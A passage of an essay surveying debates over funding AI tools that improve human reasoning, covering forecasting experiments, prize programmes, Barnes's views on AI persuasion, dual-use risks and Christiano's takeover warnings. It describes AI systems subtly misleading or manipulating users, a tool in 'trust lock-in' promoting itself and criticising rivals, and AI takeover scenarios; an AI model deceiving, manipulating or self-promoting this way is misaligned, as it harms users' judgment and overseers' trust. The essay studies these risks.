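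The estimate describes what accurate beliefs would achieve, but any single tool would improve people's beliefs only slightly. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 30% and accurate beliefs would bring it down to 15%. If the benefit is proportional, a project that moves people's beliefs one-hundredth of the way to accuracy would lower the risk by 0.15 percentage points. That would be an excellent return on a few million dollars. But the estimate is one person's judgment, and it assumes that mistaken beliefs are the main obstacle. A company director who fully understands the danger might carry on anyway because they fear a less careful rival.

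Finnveden is less sure that early choices will persist, but gives several reasons to expect it:

- People with poor tools may be unable to tell which methods are better, so bad judgment can keep itself going.
- People accept a method more readily before they know whose side it will take. Alice's supporters and opponents might agree today to trust a well-tested forecasting AI. Once it has predicted what her plan would do to rents, one side will have a reason to reject it.
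- AI companies might put steady effort into forecasting and strategic analysis, or they might use their AI almost entirely for technical research.
- If one company or government gets powerful tools long before anyone else, nobody can check what it says.

Little evidence supports this part. Finnveden admits that he may be able to imagine both good and bad outcomes only because he does not know which will happen.

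### What makes a project worth doing

A project that helps today could be useless in two years, so Finnveden applies two tests. The first is that more computing power alone should not solve the problem. The "bitter lesson" in AI research is that methods built on human knowledge tend to lose to general methods that use more computation. The second test is that industry should have little reason to do the project, which rules out work such as making AI agents better in general. He particularly likes projects that show AI companies and governments how useful AI advice could be, since they will have the best models and make many of the most important decisions.

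One of his two main examples is a set of experiments on which arguments, and which ways of splitting up a question, lead people to the truth when the answer is hard to verify. These experiments would still be needed with larger models, because they test how people respond. They are also urgent, because measuring how well people forecast with AI help takes time. Researchers could train an AI only on old data and ask it to "predict" events that have since happened, but they can't make people forget the last five years, so they have to collect people's forecasts now and wait for the outcomes.

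His other example is using AI to produce huge numbers of forecasting questions. One AI writes questions about tomorrow's news, another gives probabilities, and a third reads the next day's news and scores the forecasts. This method improves as computing power gets cheaper. Questions about the next 1 to 12 months would produce less data, but enough to show which kinds of reasoning work.

Forecasts more than a year ahead would not resolve in time for people to learn from the results. Finnveden would therefore run experiments on shorter-term forecasts. In some trials the AI would help people forecast as well as possible, while in others a team would make it as subtly misleading as they could. If people failed to notice that the AI was misleading them, they would have good reason to distrust similar advice about the distant future.

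Finnveden's forecasting example now looks weaker by his own tests. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) says that enough people probably already want to invest in forecasting, and suggests concentrating on the data, for instance by training models with no knowledge of events after a certain date. His case for experiments with people has held up better. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did something close to what he asked for when they compared how far AI moves people towards conspiracy theories with how far it moves them away.

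### What people have funded and built

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) has paid for some of this work through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered researchers and builders $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, on pilot versions of tools for reasoning and coordination. Several of the projects have continued, some with FLF's support, according to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter. A reader there asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased, and the person who replied accepted that this might still hold some tools back.

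Forethought's *Design Sketches* (December 2025) described five tools that near-term AI could make possible. One would extend the idea behind Community Notes to the whole internet, so that misleading content would come with context that a large share of readers found helpful.

In 2026, FLF offered about $200,000 in prizes for ways of using AI to build reliable collections of evidence that others could check and extend. The competition had three test cases: the origins of COVID-19, the fear that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole, and whether eggs are healthy. By October, FLF had awarded more than $200,000 and was still investing in the area.

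The dispute over COVID-19's origins shows why such tools might be useful. In 2024, two people debated the question for more than 15 hours with $100,000 at stake, and both judges decided that the virus had come from animals. Yet six independent statistical analyses of the same evidence differed by up to 23 orders of magnitude. The losing side thought the debate format greatly favoured whoever had memorised more, a problem that a shared, searchable record of the evidence could reduce.

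People outside AI safety have also taken an interest. In *The Reality Test Project*, from Eternally Radical Idea, a civil-liberties lawyer proposes using AI to challenge accepted beliefs, as an extension of the case for free speech.

Some advocates want to go much further. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, should already be trying to speed up helpful AI applications. These applications include tools for negotiation, safety research and pandemic monitoring, so tools for human judgment would get only part of the effort. Fellowships and prizes can pay for prototypes, but Forethought thinks the best tools may eventually need computing budgets that only AI companies, governments and major donors could provide.

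### If alignment would supply loyal advisors

If developers learned to make AI do what its users intend, they could build honest advisors without a separate research programme. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate with Christiano, came close to this view in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She described the gap between training an AI to persuade and training it to explain correctly as a special case of the alignment problem. She thought protecting people from manipulative AI would very likely require progress on alignment, and estimated that the threat from persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" than that from more standard alignment failures.

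Barnes was unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, as one example of how hard alignment is, or as just one of the ways the world could change over the next decade or two. The tenfold difference depends on separating persuasion from alignment. She also suggested that about a quarter of disasters resembling alignment failures would involve society-wide persuasion, and that nearly all would involve some deception.

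Even a tenfold difference in danger would justify some work on persuasion. Suppose each doubling of effort on either problem removes the same share of the original danger. The best split is then proportional to the sizes of the two dangers, so persuasion should get one-eleventh of the effort, or about 9%. It should get more if the work is easier or fewer people are already doing it. Barnes thought that work on persuasion could be well worthwhile if it was fairly tractable, and that most of it would also help with alignment.

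Much of her essay is about whether strong persuasion would arrive before AI that can make long-term plans. She gave a 30% chance that, at least a year before such AI, developers could build an assistant that about half of its users would consult rather than their friends on questions whose answers they could not check. She gave a 15% chance for an AI that could win that kind of trust from people who knew it might be lying. She called these numbers "very made-up". The gap between persuasion and planning may already have closed. According to BetaKit, Christiano told reporters in October 2026 that AI systems had shown the potential to carry out sophisticated plans over time.

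Barnes was more worried about a danger that this would not remove. Developers might solve alignment in a narrow sense while people still lacked the philosophical competence to stop persuasion from distorting how they reflect on their values. An AI that faithfully serves a campaigner will help persuade Bob. In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai again called philosophy the hardest case.

Alignment might also come too late. Christiano thinks his own Alignment Research Center's chance of success is closer to 10% than 50%. Other groups are trying other methods, but he thinks it is unclear which will work or when.

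In practice, the two sides agree on much of the research. Debate and amplification came from people working on alignment, and Finnveden includes the same kind of work among his favourite projects. They differ more over work that alignment researchers would probably not do, such as finding out whether Bob understands his advisor's corrections, or getting people to use a warden.

### Waiting for better models

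Another reason to hold back is that a later model might build a better tool in an afternoon. The clearest statements of this argument come from Forethought, which mostly rejects it. In 2025, Forethought accepted that some current work would soon be obsolete, and that waiting makes sense when someone could do the job cheaply later. In a 2026 article, it went further and said it expected that anyone willing to spend enough on computing power would be able to build strong tools quickly.

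One reply is that a short delay matters if it changes whether the defence or the threat comes first. Suppose a powerful new kind of persuader arrives in March, and a good defence would arrive in September without any special effort. A project that brings the defence forward by eight months would have it ready in January, two months before the persuader instead of six months after. Barnes thought there was probably a "point of no return", after which the people who control very persuasive systems could take over any attempt to certify which AIs are truthful. People who had adopted good filters before then would have some protection.

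Trust may also take longer to build than software. Forethought worries about "trust lock-in", in which a mediocre tool becomes popular early, then recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Careful developers would not prevent this by waiting, because another tool would get the advantage of being first.

Some of the data also takes human time to collect. If developers want thousands of examples of decisions people consider wise, or records of how researchers argue through a problem, more AI labour may not speed up collection much.

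Developers also need a way to tell whether a more capable model's help is any good. Coding agents improved quickly partly because developers can test whether a program works. They have no similar test for whether an explanation helped someone understand something or merely left them satisfied. If developers use current AI to judge new tools, the AI's subtle errors could grow instead of shrinking.

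Waiting therefore seems sensible for software that adds little to an existing model, unless the aim is to get people used to the software. Waiting makes less sense for long experiments with people, independent testing, or a public record of how often a tool has been right.

### Research that could help persuaders

Finding out what convinces people could help anyone who wants to mislead them. In one of Barnes's pessimistic scenarios, technology companies respond to public anger about fake news by using AI to attach "context" to posts, and they refine the context by measuring how well it counters disinformation. Experts and authorities decide which beliefs the context should encourage. She says this would be very similar to training an AI for persuasion. A company with such a system could use it to promote quite different beliefs.

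Barnes and Finnveden both treat this as a reason to choose projects carefully, and neither concludes that researchers should give up on defensive tools. Finnveden says work on AI advice would favour truth only if developers look for truth-seeking methods rather than just making their models more persuasive.

Researchers can check this by testing a method on dishonest persuaders as well as honest ones. Suppose a new way of presenting evidence moves people four points closer to true beliefs. If it also moves them four points closer to false ones, publishing it would help liars as much as honest advisors. If it moves them only one point closer to false ones, it would help honest advisors more. The accuracy rule tested by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did well by this standard because it weakened misleading arguments much more than honest ones.

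Developers should not assume that general progress in persuasion will favour the truth. In 2024, Finnveden cited a "web of lies" test in which models seemed much better at persuading people of true things than false ones. Later experiments on conspiracy theories found no reliable advantage for true claims.

It is also unclear how much persuaders would gain from published research. Barnes puts worldwide spending on digital advertising at roughly $400 billion in 2020, and advertisers can already learn what works from clicks and sales. But she notes that only a few organisations are good at developing powerful new AI, so a method published by one of them might give persuaders something they would not have found themselves. The concern is greatest for research that looks for human weaknesses, as Davidson proposed, and much smaller for tests of whether an advisor flatters its users.

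### Slowing AI development first

On 9 November 2026, in the first of three public lectures in Toronto, Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could not stop them. He thought much of the risk lay later in that period but saw meaningful risk even in the next 6 to 12 months.

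Two months earlier, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). In Toronto, he said that any number was a subjective opinion, but he had clearly become more alarmed. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. In a year, the share that AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40%. He also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two-thirds.

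If he is right, most tools for the public would arrive too late, because developers have to build and test them and people have to learn to trust them. Slowing AI down would give these tools and all the other defences more time. Two of the three people who proposed debate in 2018, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, want a slowdown straight away. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's position as a call to pause progress on the most advanced AI algorithms until security and alignment are ready. When an interviewer from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked Irving when would be the right time to slow down, he answered "Now".

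Neither Irving nor Christiano has rejected defensive tools. Irving also recommends investing in defences against persuasion, which a government could do without waiting for others to agree. In the second of his Toronto lectures, Christiano listed manipulation campaigns among the threats that more powerful AI could worsen (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

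Forethought similarly argues that a small group can often speed up a helpful application by itself, while delaying a dangerous one may require broad agreement. Better tools might even help to bring about a slowdown. Irving thinks fewer than ten people could make one happen if they all agreed. If those people disagree because some of them underestimate the danger, a forecasting AI that they all trusted could help, as Finnveden hopes. If they all understand the danger but do not trust one another, a way to check that everyone is keeping an agreement would be more useful. Forethought's list of useful applications includes AI for negotiating treaties and verifying compliance.

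Short timelines therefore change which tools are worth building. With only a year left, it would make sense to focus on tools that already work and on the few people making the biggest decisions. Tools for voters like Bob become more valuable if there is more time. Christiano's September estimate implied an 85% chance of getting through three years without a catastrophic loss of control, and in that case the gradual erosion of human judgment would still be a problem.

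### What should change people's minds

Researchers could settle parts of these disagreements with evidence. The table also includes two views from earlier in the debate: that people exaggerate the threat from AI persuasion, and that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them.

| View | Premise it rejects | Finding that should change its holders' minds |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in reasoning tools early | Good tools will arrive in time without special effort | Ordinary commercial assistants help people reach accurate beliefs as well as specially funded tools do, or leaders make the same decisions after their beliefs become more accurate |
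| Solve alignment first | Loyal advisors need much research beyond alignment | AI that reliably follows its users' instructions still leads them away from what they conclude after weeks of study |
| Wait for better models | An early start has lasting benefits | People stay with the first tool they trusted after a clearly better one appears, or new models improve at mathematics and coding but hardly at all at helping people judge hard questions |
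| Avoid research that could help persuaders | Researchers can help honest advisors more than liars | A published method makes true claims much more persuasive and gives little help to persuaders who are trying to mislead |
| Slow AI development first | Reasoning tools can make a difference before AI becomes uncontrollable | Officials or company leaders who use the tools reach a workable agreement to slow down that similar groups without them do not reach |
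| Treat AI persuasion as a minor threat | AI can change people's views substantially outside experiments | A slight slant in an assistant that people use every day moves their views further each month for a year |
| Protect people's bargaining power first | Better judgment can preserve people's influence | Well-informed voters keep winning laws that protect their interests in places where governments depend less and less on human work |
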